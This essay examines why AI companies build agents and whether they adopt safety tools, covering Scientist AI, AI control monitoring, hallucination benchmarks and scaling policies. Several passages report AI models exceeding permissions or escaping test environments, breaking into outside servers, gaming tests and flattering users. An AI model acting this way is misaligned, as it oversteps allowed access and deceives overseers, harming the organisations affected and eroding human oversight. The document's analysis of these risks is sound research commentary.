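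He thinks companies would have commercial reasons to agree, because they could reuse well-tested parts and would not have to pack every ability into one system that rewrites itself. He calls human oversight in design work "not an impediment, but a source of value", because the purpose of a design is to give people what they want. He accepts that the need for speed will push people to hand over tactical decisions to AI, as in missile defence and financial trading. But he expects leaders to stay in charge of strategic decisions, since a system that can make excellent decisions can also give them excellent options to choose from.

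Drexler concludes that general, self-modifying agents offer "no compelling value", but he thinks people will probably build them "unless actively prevented", because many dream of doing so and advanced services would make them easier to build. He sees no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, and warns that services working together could start to behave like an agent that nobody designed. Companies might therefore still build dangerous AI even if he is right about what is profitable.

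Language models have since weakened part of Drexler's case. He expected a general agent to be harder to build than a set of specialised services, but one model can now translate, summarise and write software. A developer can turn it into an agent by giving it access to other programs and letting it keep working on a goal. Drexler has acknowledged that general agents may be easier to build than he had thought.

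### A predictor without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI. One part would generate theories to explain its data, and the other would use those theories to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. Scientists could ask it which experiment would best distinguish between competing theories, then run the experiment themselves. It could also check the actions that AI agents propose and help researchers design more capable AI.

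Bengio and his co-authors fear that training language models to imitate human writing passes on human drives such as self-preservation, and that rewarding the models for answers people like teaches them to influence people. Scientist AI would instead treat writing as evidence to explain. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that says its product is safe. The system would record that the company said so and treat whether the product is safe as a separate question.

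The design has several features meant to stop the predictor from becoming an agent:

- It learns from a fixed set of data, and never earns a reward for what happens after it gives an answer.
- It keeps no memory from one question to the next.
- Users can ask what would happen if nobody saw the answer. This should prevent predictions like the one in Yudkowsky's example, which came true because the patient read it.
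- It starts out favouring short theories. Each extra bit of length halves a theory's initial probability, so a hidden goal that took ten extra bits to describe would make a theory 1,024 times less likely at the outset.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue mathematically that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To do serious harm, the predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. Such patterns should be rare, and nothing in training would reward them. The proof depends on assumptions about how training behaves, and it doesn't cover misuse or honest mistakes.

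Before releasing an answer, the predictor would also check it by comparing the odds of harm if it answered with the odds if it didn't. It would withhold the answer if the difference between the natural logarithms of those odds was above a set limit. If answering raised the chance of harm from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the difference would be about 2.3, so a limit of 2 would block the answer.

Companies can't yet adopt the complete system. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues describe what the stage that separates claims from facts must do, but they don't give a finished algorithm for it. A company could also turn a finished predictor into an agent by asking it how to reach some goal, acting on the answer and feeding back the results, which would undo much of the safety.

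Bengio and colleagues think that profit and military competition favour more autonomous systems, and that only global coordination can solve this. Their 2025 proposal doesn't rely on companies choosing the safer design out of self-interest. They hope countries will find it easier to agree on rules if safer designs can provide many of AI's benefits.

### One repair with an adviser and with an agent

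The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that AI advisers will lose to AI agents because people are slow. For example, suppose an online shop charges some customers twice, and the first attempt to fix the fault fails a test.

| Step | Who does it with an adviser | Who does it with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the fault | Engineer | Engineer |
| Fetch the payment records | Engineer | Agent |
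| Work out a change | Adviser | Agent |
| Edit the software | Engineer | Agent |
| Run the tests | Engineer | Agent |
| Report the failed test | Engineer | Nobody |
| Work out a second change | Adviser | Agent |
| Edit the software again | Engineer | Agent |
| Run the tests again | Engineer | Agent |
| Approve and release the repair | Engineer | Engineer |

The engineer has eight steps with the adviser and two with the agent. If each human step takes 10 minutes and the AI needs 10 minutes in total, the repair takes 90 minutes with the adviser and 30 with the agent. If the AI becomes ten times as fast, the times fall to 81 and 21 minutes. However good the AI gets, the repair with the adviser takes at least 80 minutes. Branwen makes the same point with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slowest step limits the gain from speeding up the others.

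The company could save another 10 minutes by letting the agent release its own repairs, but then nobody would check a change before it reached customers. It would be safer to have the agent work on a copy of the shop's software, with no access to real payments, and to keep requiring the engineer's approval. This still takes only two human steps, and it is close to what Drexler means by a service. It gives the company most of the speed while limiting the damage the agent can do.

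The approval is useful only if the engineer reads and understands the change. Branwen expects people to check less as they come to trust a system, and to lose the skills needed to check it.

A predictor could take over some of this work. *AI Safety* describes one that estimates the benefits and harms of a software change before an agent makes it. As an invented example, suppose agents propose 10,000 changes a month, of which 10 are harmful. The predictor flags nine of the harmful changes and 2% of the sound ones. Engineers then review about 209 changes instead of 10,000. At 10 minutes each, this takes 35 hours instead of nearly 1,700. One harmful change gets through. A company could well want a predictor like this, but it would buy one so that it could use more agents. An agent trying to hide something might also get more harmful changes past the predictor than in this example.

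### Whether agents also learn better

Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent as well as faster, because a system that can act can choose what to learn from. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, first learned to predict the moves of human players. It then improved from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself, because it could try positions that never appeared in human games. Branwen adds that an agent can always choose to only answer questions, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool.

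Much of this learning doesn't require power over the outside world. AlphaGo improved by playing Go, and many of Branwen's examples involve a program choosing which data to study or how long to spend on a problem. Scientist AI would get some of the same advantage by choosing informative experiments for people to run. Language models also learned a great deal by predicting existing text. Branwen replies that this text records what people did and planned, so a model that imitates it also learns to imitate agents.

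Branwen's commercial argument is stronger. He writes that people want to arrive somewhere without driving, and that directions are a poor substitute. In chess tournaments where people team up with programs, the people at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, teams increasingly won because the humans on the opposing team made mistakes, sometimes just by clicking on the wrong square. Branwen accepts that laws and fear of rare disasters may slow the spread of agents, but he thinks "the pressure will always be there".

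The same pressure can change a product that only gives advice. YouTube used to recommend videos by predicting what a viewer would watch next. It then adopted a method that also accounts for how recommendations change what people watch later, and one of its developers called this the site's biggest single improvement in two years. Drexler warns that companies competing for customers may favour appealing advice over true advice. OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o shows that this can happen even when the AI is not an agent. A company that sells only advice still has to be careful about what it rewards its AI for.

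### What the market shows

Karnofsky's prediction about the default has held up poorly. According to Bengio and colleagues, the leading companies were increasingly focused on general agents by early 2025. In late 2026, those companies sell agents that work on long tasks with little supervision. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Aren't AIs just tools?* that companies build agents because they make business sense and users want them. Customers could usually ask the same model for advice and do the rest themselves, so many are evidently willing to pay to avoid that work.

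This makes it less likely that companies will sell only AI that gives advice. It is less clearly evidence against Drexler's view, because he expected companies to sell agents for limited tasks. A customer who hires an agent to repair a shop's software wants a working shop and has no use for an agent with goals beyond that. Similarly, Waymo's passengers pay for a machine that acts for them only by driving.

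However, an AI given a limited task can still act outside it. Anthropic's models broke into real organisations during security exercises that should have been contained. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. They argue that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven, whatever its developers intended. Companies that want to sell limited AI services may therefore need better ways to enforce those limits.

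The popularity of agents also doesn't show that a design like Scientist AI would fail commercially. Nobody has offered customers a finished version, and the leading developers have put far more money and computing power into agents. A fair test would give both designs similar resources and compare them on work such as drug research, where laboratory experiments may take months and a few extra human steps would add little delay. Trading and software repair would probably favour agents much more.

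Prices also leave out harm to outsiders. In the repair example, the agent saves an hour of the engineer's time, worth perhaps $100. Suppose it sometimes causes an accident that costs the company $1 million and other people $9 million. A company that counts only its own losses should prefer the agent unless the chance of an accident is above 1 in 10,000 per repair. If the company had to pay for all the damage, it should switch to the adviser once the chance rose above 1 in 100,000. Between those two figures, a company that counts only its own losses should choose the agent, even though the adviser would cost less when everyone's losses are included.

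## Are available safety tools used, and do they lower the risk?

AI companies mostly sell agents, so safety depends heavily on the tools developers apply to those agents. A company that considers only its own interests will use a tool if

*k* < *dL* + *s*

Here *k* is the cost of the tool, *d* is how much it lowers the chance of an accident, *L* is what an accident would cost the company, and *s* is the extra profit from customers who want a safer product. Harm to anyone else doesn't appear in the rule.

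Suppose a system for monitoring agents costs a company $60 million a year, including the cost of delays, and cuts the yearly chance of a serious accident from 2% to 1%. An accident would cost the company $3 billion and other people $47 billion. Using the system would save the company an expected $30 million a year and earn it another $10 million from sales. That $40 million is less than the system costs, so the company doesn't use it. But the system would prevent $500 million of expected damage a year to the company and others, more than eight times its cost.

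The company would change its mind if the tool cost less than $40 million, if safety brought in more than $30 million in sales, or if courts made it pay for more of the damage. It also has to judge correctly how well the tool works. If it thinks the tool cuts the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, it won't pay even $15 million for it.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that developers are more likely to adopt a safety method if it is simple to add and does little damage to a model's other abilities. The people who design safety tools have the most control over both of these. The paper's method adds artificial text to the data used in pretraining, when a model learns from a huge collection of writing. It requires no new algorithms and affects general abilities only slightly.

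### Getting a known fix into a model

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind said in an interview with 80,000 Hours, recorded in December 2025 and released in 2026, that his team now knows what it needs to do. He said the hard part is adding a safety measure to Gemini, Google's main AI model, while still meeting the model's many other requirements. Each change takes a long time to make and check, so the company can make only a few safety changes at once.

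According to a summary by the interviewer, Robert Wiblin, this has changed who Shah's team needs. The team has less use for researchers who want to find the ideal method and write a paper about it, and more use for people, often software engineers, who will get an obvious improvement into the product.

A tool can therefore pass the adoption rule and still go unused. Suppose a company knows of 12 safety measures that would each be worth their cost, but its engineers have time to add only four before the next release. The engineers also have to weigh each measure against changes that would make the model faster or more capable.

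Shah advises outsiders to think of AI companies as "apathetic" rather than enemies. He says the companies do care, and that Google DeepMind pays for a safety team it didn't need to have. But everyone there is busy, so anyone who wants a company to adopt a tool should explain exactly what to do and why it won't harm anything else the company wants.

Shah's best example of useful outside work is research on "AI control" by Redwood Research, a nonprofit. Redwood divides models into trusted ones, which are unlikely to secretly work against their developers, and untrusted ones, which are more capable and might. A developer can have a trusted model check an untrusted model's work, then measure how much this improves safety and reduces usefulness. Google already planned to monitor its models, but Shah says the research gave the company a better way to judge how well monitoring works.

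Launch schedules also affect testing. A company wants to release a finished model as soon as it can, so tests required before launch must be quick. Shah's team can ask for more time, within limits. He would rather test for dangerous abilities on a separate schedule, with a safety margin. Google does test before every launch for some kinds of bad behaviour, such as helping to write suicide notes, and Shah says it won't launch a model that does badly enough on these tests.

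Shah's team can't veto a launch. If he thinks a model is unsafe, he tells his manager, Anca Dragan, who also helps lead Gemini's later training. If Dragan agrees, she advises the people above her not to launch it. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can overrule them all. Shah dislikes the idea of a veto because it implies that the safety team and the company are opponents. He sees his job as giving decision-makers the right information.

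Shah is one employee describing one company, Google, and he has some reason to describe his employer kindly. But his claim that Google leaves many useful safety measures undone isn't especially flattering. If he is right, a company can sincerely want to avoid disaster and still be slow to use the tools it has.

Shah's account also suggests that outside proposals do better when they come with a plan. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a "rushed reasonable developer" that is short of time but trades safety against usefulness sensibly. Such a developer would judge a tool mainly by how much it reduces the AI's usefulness. Redwood Research accepts that in other situations the loss of usefulness may account for less than half of what makes a measure politically feasible.

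A public incident can lead a company to prioritize a safety problem. After its AI broke into Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI built a test of whether models exceed their permissions when given a difficult or impossible task. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that, without the safeguards it adds to its products, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did this in 48% of cases and Astra never did. But this is OpenAI's own test, and a model may do better on a test inspired by a known incident than in a situation nobody has thought of.

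### How often models guess

Language models can give made-up answers instead of responding "I don't know." This problem is well known and outsiders can measure it, so they can compare what different companies have done about it.

Many developers want their models to do well on public tests, and a test that counts only right answers encourages guessing, because a guess is sometimes right and loses no points when it is wrong. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that subtracts points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer. Its questions cover subjects such as law, health and software engineering.

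The test also produces a guessing rate, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis calls the "hallucination rate". Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right, including those it declined or answered only partly. In the firm's tests in the autumn of 2026, the leading developers' models had very different rates:

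| Model | Developer | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 59% |

The guessing rate, *h*, applies only to the questions a model doesn't get right, so a rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of its answers are wrong. If a model gets a share *c* of all questions right, it gets a share *h*(1 − *c*) wrong. Its net score is the share right minus the share wrong. Out of 100 questions, Carbon gets about 59 right and 5 wrong, for a net score of 54, while Opus 5.5 gets about 65 right and 17 wrong, for a net score of 48.

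Opus therefore gives about six more right answers than Carbon and 12 more wrong ones. Someone looking for ideas that are easy to check may prefer Opus, but a pharmacist probably wouldn't. On these figures, Carbon is the better choice for customers if a wrong answer harms them more than about half as much as a right answer helps them.

A low rate can also be a sign that a model is barely useful. A model that refused every question would score 0%. According to Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the test in September 2026, at 1%.

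Google has shown how quickly a developer can reduce guessing. In November 2025 its best model guessed on 88% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The next version's rate was 38 percentage points lower, and by the following autumn the rate for Google's Argon was 4%. OpenAI's rate also fell, from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It was higher for GPT-6.2 Astra, at 59%, but that doesn't necessarily mean OpenAI's models got worse, because in October Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy.

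These results don't show how Google achieved them or whether its rivals could easily copy the method. They also don't show that Google's models became more reliable at everything. When the model with the 38-point improvement came out, The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that the model did worse than its predecessor on The Decoder's own fact-checking test.

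The differences between companies fit the adoption rule. Guessing mostly hurts users, and a developer gains from reducing it only if customers notice and care. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) says a low rate of guessing could become a significant selling point. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* instead opens by promoting better results, lower costs, and slides and spreadsheets that read less like AI.

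Customers can also find it hard to compare claims. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which the company later revised (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimates. Artificial Analysis put the same model's rate at 51%. Different tests can both be accurate, but a customer who saw only the 4.2% would get a very different impression of the model from one who saw only the 51%.

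Guessing is a mild fault compared with AI that threatens people, and users can notice it. If developers differ this much on a problem for which an outside firm publishes measurements, they may differ even more on problems that outsiders can't measure.

### Grading companies from outside

A safety scorecard could do for a company's precautions what Artificial Analysis does for guessing. Shah's favourite is AI Lab Watch, which grades companies on how well they guard against extinction and other severe catastrophes. Its creator, Zach Stein-Perlman, works out what each company did and didn't do from its governance documents, its safety assessments and the reports it publishes with new models.

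Shah told 80,000 Hours that he believes at least some of the conclusions in Stein-Perlman's scorecard, which he can't usually say of other scorecards. He hopes that companies will one day compete for the best grade and advertise it. That competition would raise *s*, the gain in sales in the adoption rule. But he wasn't sure the scorecard was having any useful effect yet, and it was the work of one person, who Shah thought spent perhaps half his time on it.

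This method relies on what companies publish. It can reveal that a company skipped a test, but not that the company ran a test badly and left that out of its report. Shah would prefer outside evaluators who have enough access to check for themselves and could publish redacted findings. Such evaluators need good security, because test results on biological weapons, for example, could help someone build one.

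### When a safer step leads to more steps

A company may adopt a safety tool and then take more risks because of it. Suppose it plans one large increase in the power of its AI, with a 4% chance of disaster. A new tool cuts that chance to 2% per increase, and the company now feels safe enough to make three. Its chance of avoiding disaster in all three is 0.98³, or about 94.1%, so the total risk rises from 4% to about 5.9%.

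With two steps, the total risk would be 3.96%, almost the same as before. To make three steps safer than the original one, the tool would have to cut the risk of each to less than about 1.35%. The result also depends on how many steps the company would have taken without the tool. If it would have taken three anyway, the total risk would have been 11.5%, and the tool has roughly halved it.

Researchers use the term "risk compensation" for people taking more risk when they are better protected. Drivers may go a little faster when they wear seatbelts, but usually not enough to cancel out the safety benefit. Modeling Cooperation, which built an interactive version of a model by the political scientist Robert Trager and colleagues, argues that competition could make risk compensation worse in AI. If a safety breakthrough lets every company push its AI further at the same risk, a company that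 holds back may lose to its competitors.

In Trager's model, a company chooses a level of performance, and higher performance is less safe. A safety breakthrough makes every level of performance safer but also gives the company a reason to choose a higher one. Performance has a ceiling, beyond which further gains cost too much to be practical.

To see why the ceiling matters, suppose the highest practical performance is 10 units. A fairly cautious company will go as far as it can without exceeding a 10% risk of disaster, while a careless one always goes to the ceiling. Better tools then have these effects:

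| Risk per unit of performance | Cautious company | Careless company |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5 units, 10% risk | 10 units, 20% risk |
| 1% | 10 units, 10% risk | 10 units, 10% risk |
| 0.5% | 10 units, 5% risk | 10 units, 5% risk |

The first improvement does not make the cautious company safer, because the company uses all of it to increase performance. The second halves the company's risk, because it cannot increase performance any further. Both improvements make the careless company safer. Small safety improvements may therefore help most at companies that care least about safety, provided those companies use them.

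Modeling Cooperation also describes a special case in which a breakthrough raises the total risk. The case requires restrictive assumptions about how the breakthrough works and how companies win, and the group thinks it is highly unlikely in practice. The model leaves out the chance that safety research also raises the performance ceiling, which would bring back some of the risk.

GPT-6.2 came with both stronger safeguards and more dangerous abilities. OpenAI rated both versions, Astra and Sol, a "critical" risk in cybersecurity and a "high" risk in biology and chemistry, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). Astra was also OpenAI's first public model with a "high" rating for its ability to speed up AI development. OpenAI responded with more monitoring and stricter filters, and released both models to paying customers. Better filters may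 have made the release safer, made OpenAI willing to release something it would otherwise have held back, or both.

### The doomed rock climber

The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne go further in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't stop her from falling eventually, so it would be kinder to refuse and let her break an ankle now. They argue that safety measures for AI may be like the chalk:

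1. AI will have a serious safety failure at some point.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result will be.
3. Safety measures delay the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. People shouldn't do things that they expect to make matters worse.

They use "serious failure" to mean something like an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people. They present the argument as a puzzle and ask readers who dislike the conclusion to say which premise is false.

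Cappelen and colleagues argue that every safety measure depends on fallible people and equipment, and that safety gets harder to improve as it nears perfection, while causing damage doesn't require such precision. They are answering the optimistic view that failure isn't certain because safety could improve faster than danger grows. AI could also help with safety, but if its power to protect and its power to harm were evenly matched, the power to harm would only have to get ahead briefly for safety to fail.

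Another argument is that a fall teaches the climber something. Cappelen and colleagues reply that if chalk is a bad idea on one climb, it is a bad idea on every climb. They are more sympathetic to measures that both prevent a failure and soften it, such as handles on the cliff that the climber can hold as she climbs and grab if she falls.

The argument depends mostly on the first premise. Suppose that without a tool, AI is certain to fail and do one unit of damage. With the tool, a failure would come later and do three units of damage, but it might never happen. The tool is worth using if it brings the chance of failure below one in three. If the later failure would do ten units of damage, the chance has to be below one in ten. An imperfect tool can pass this test, but it has to do more than postpone the failure.

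This makes the argument most convincing for tools that hide small failures without fixing their cause. A filter that blocks a model's obvious misbehaviour could remove the warning signs that Shah expects developers to learn from. A tool that reveals why the model misbehaves gives developers more warning, and could persuade the company to stop development.

Safety tools can also reduce one risk while increasing another. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that methods for controlling an AI's behaviour in fine detail may make the AI less likely to take over but more useful to someone who wants to cause a catastrophe. It calls for research into methods that prevent a takeover without giving users so much control, and suggests that alignment papers briefly assess how people could misuse their methods.

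### When better tools make waiting cheaper

In Trager's model, safety research helps a company go further. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that it can also give companies a reason to slow down. In the paper's model, two companies decide at every moment how fast to improve their AI, while safety research advances at its own steady speed. There is no risk as long as AI doesn't get ahead of safety research. Once the leading company's AI does, a disaster that would end both companies' profits could happen at any time.

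The companies can race, or they can keep pace with safety research. Let *g* be the speed of safety research as a share of the companies' top speed, and *m* the rate at which profits grow when both race. In the simplest case, the risk is a constant λ (lambda) a year whenever AI is ahead. Both companies then do at least as well by pacing together as by racing together if

λ ≥ (1 − *g*)*m*

If racing makes profits grow by 10% a year and safety research moves at half the companies' top speed, the risk has to be at least 5% a year for pacing to be the better choice. If safety research moves at nine tenths of their top speed, a risk of 1% a year is enough, because the companies give up much less by waiting for it.

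That doesn't guarantee they will wait. When the risk is neither very low nor very high, each company will wait or race depending on which it expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh find that a race is possible even when safety research moves almost as fast as the companies. Waiting is also harder to sustain when companies can hide what their unreleased models can do, because one could build a lead before the other noticed. Both companies in this model care only about profit, so they would be more willing to wait if they also cared about the harm to everyone else.

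Companies may also get less from a tool when all of them use it. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models AI agents that divide their computing power between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing a test without solving the problem behind it. The more computing power the agents divert in total, the more likely a loss that affects every company. Companies can pay for verification, which reduces an agent's incentive to divert computing power.

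When every company does more verification, agents do more useful work, so companies want more workers to go with it and wages rise. Higher wages make the useful work less profitable. The agents' goals include profit, so this restores some of their incentive to divert computing power. Pinter finds that spending more on verification may therefore fail to make people better off. People can gain if companies together shift a little spending from expanding AI capacity to verification. A company acting alone has less reason to do this because it ignores how its own investment adds to the risk for everyone else.

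## What companies have done when caution was costly

To find out how people behave when caution means losing ground to a rival, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paid pairs of strangers to act as competing technology companies. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. In each round, both players chose at the same moment between two moves:

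- A safe move took the company forward 1 step and carried no risk.
- An unsafe move took it forward 1.5 steps and raised the chance of a setback.

A race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and a tie split the prize. Players also earned points in every round, 1 each if both were safe and 2 each if both were unsafe. If only one was unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the safe player earned 0.6.

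Only players who won or tied a race could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in it. The chance of a setback was the share of a player's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player in the 60% group, half of whose moves were unsafe, faced a 30% chance.

The table shows what a player could expect to earn, on average, if both players made the same choice in every round.

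| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

In the 60% and 90% groups, two players who always chose the safe move would each earn more than twice as much as two who never did. Yet players in both groups chose the unsafe move 56% of the time, compared with 64% in the 10% group. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. People who took bigger risks in a separate gambling task didn't take significantly more risks in the race.

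Players may have ignored the higher maximum because they didn't have to be reckless to win. Against a rival who was always safe, one unsafe move in nine rounds was enough to win the whole prize. Even in the 90% group, that move had only a 10% chance of causing a setback, so the player could expect about 99 points instead of 59. The rival then had the same reason to make two unsafe moves.

The rival's previous move was the best predictor of whether a player would make an unsafe move. If that previous move was unsafe, the player's odds of choosing an unsafe move were about 2.4 times as high, enough to raise a 50% chance to 70%.

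The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just been safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe move by about a third, which would turn a 50% chance into 57%. This result was barely statistically significant, and not significant when the analysis left out how players had behaved in the first round. Among players who had just made an unsafe move, those further ahead were, if anything, more likely to make another. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after the data did not support their original predictions.

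We can't infer from the experiment how often a real company would take risks. The players were 28 on average and competed for a couple of pounds, and nobody outside the game could get hurt. A setback hit only players who won or tied, whereas in Rohin Shah's argument a disaster ruins every developer. Because every player had a rival, we also can't tell how much of the risk-taking came from competition. The experiment does suggest that people tend to respond to a rival's risk-taking by taking risks too, even when they bear the risk themselves. Some AI companies have written policies about when they may respond to rivals in a similar way.

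### What the policies allow if a rival is careless

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. In the policy's original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if models advanced faster than the company could add the necessary precautions.

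Anthropic's promise had an exception from the start. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces how that exception grew. OpenAI added its own exception when it revised its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025.

| Policy | When the company may do less | What it must still do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | In an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe | The exception was narrow, so the other promises stood |
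| Anthropic, second version | When another developer passes, or is about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent precautions | Invest heavily in making the case for US government action |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | When a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Confirm the facts, announce the change, avoid meaningfully raising overall risk, and stay safer than the rival |
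| Anthropic, February 2026 | It no longer promises the most demanding precautions unless other companies adopt them or it has a clear lead | Keep its existing precautions, and try to match a rival's better ones if the cost is similar |

OpenAI reasoned that a rival's release could raise the risk to the world so much that OpenAI's own safeguards would do less good. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this clause. OpenAI said it would stay safer than the rival "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety", but that ties its minimum standard to the least careful company. If a rival's filters blocked 60% of dangerous requests, OpenAI could satisfy this condition by blocking 61%, though it would still have to show that overall risk hadn't meaningfully increased.

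OpenAI's reasoning is fairly convincing for misuse, because a criminal who can already get help with a cyberattack from a rival's model gains little from a second model that will also help. It is much less convincing for threatening AI, because one company's dangerous agent doesn't make another company's agent any less dangerous. If two companies each run an agent with an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is almost 2%. Safeguards on the second agent prevent almost as much harm as they would if the first didn't exist. So if OpenAI interprets its condition about overall risk honestly, it should not treat a rival's lack of safeguards against misaligned models as a reason to relax its own.

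The framework also requires OpenAI to halt development of a model that reaches the "critical" level until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 despite its critical rating in cybersecurity. OpenAI may have specified the safeguards by then, so it didn't necessarily break its own rule. But under the 2025 framework, OpenAI's leaders can reject an internal group's recommendation on whether safeguards are sufficient.

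### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's old policy had a threshold for AI that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Once a model reached it, Anthropic had to develop a case explaining the main misalignment risks and how it had dealt with them.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) said that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that it was becoming harder to rule this out with confidence. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, as it had promised. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy with version 3.0, which dropped the threshold, the obligation attached to it and the promise to pause.

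Anthropic gave several reasons in its announcement of the new version. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but its tests rarely gave a clear answer. For example, its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests didn't show that the risk was high either, and by the time slower laboratory studies finished, more powerful models had come out.

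The American government had also moved slowly on safety, and some of the strictest precautions might be impossible for one company. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining the future requirements to be easy to meet, but it said this would have undermined the policy's intent. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, it also cited "heightened competition".

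Another problem, according to Williams and Freund, was that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit crossing a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive precautions or even a pause. A company in that position can harm safety without lying, by interpreting every doubtful test result in its own favour.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates what the company will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to keep its current precautions, including filters against chemical and biological weapons, and to publish a list of safety goals, called a Frontier Safety Roadmap, and a risk report every three to six months. It will publicly grade its own progress on the goals, but says they are not "hard commitments".

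Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the change as Anthropic basically giving up on hard commitments. Williams and Freund also disliked it at first, but came to see it more favourably. They had never thought a pause was likely, and they prefer an honest policy to promises that Anthropic wouldn't keep. They still worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without publishing equally detailed risk reports. They also think Anthropic should push harder for regulation if it believes the problem needs collective action.

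The revision is strong evidence that competition can weaken a company's commitments, since Anthropic gave competition as a reason for it. Anthropic feared that if it slowed down alone, less responsible companies would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. This is Grace's point about harm that someone else would cause anyway. But Anthropic dropped the promise before it had to choose between pausing and breaking it, so nobody knows which it would have chosen.

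The old policy did change some of Anthropic's behaviour while it was in force. Anthropic says it developed better filters because of the policy's requirements, and it switched them on for relevant models in May 2025 without being certain they were necessary. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. These companies took precautions before anyone had proved they were needed, as we would expect if the self-interest argument is right. But Anthropic described the cost as reasonable, so its example doesn't show what a company would do if precautions threatened its position.

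### Models that companies held back

In April 2026 Anthropic finished Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, and decided not to sell it to the public. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) called this unusual. The model was very good at finding security flaws in software, which is useful to both defenders and attackers of computer systems.

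Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) says that companies critical to the internet and open-source maintainers had priority. According to the programmer Simon Willison, the partners included Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic offered $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations.

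This is good evidence that a company will sometimes give up sales to avoid harm to others. Anthropic had a finished product that many customers would presumably have bought, and it withheld it from most of them. It also had selfish reasons to be careful, because a wave of cyberattacks using its model would have been easy to trace back to the company. The cost to Anthropic is harder to judge, because it could still charge its partners, credits cost a company less than their face value, and news of a model too dangerous to sell is good publicity.

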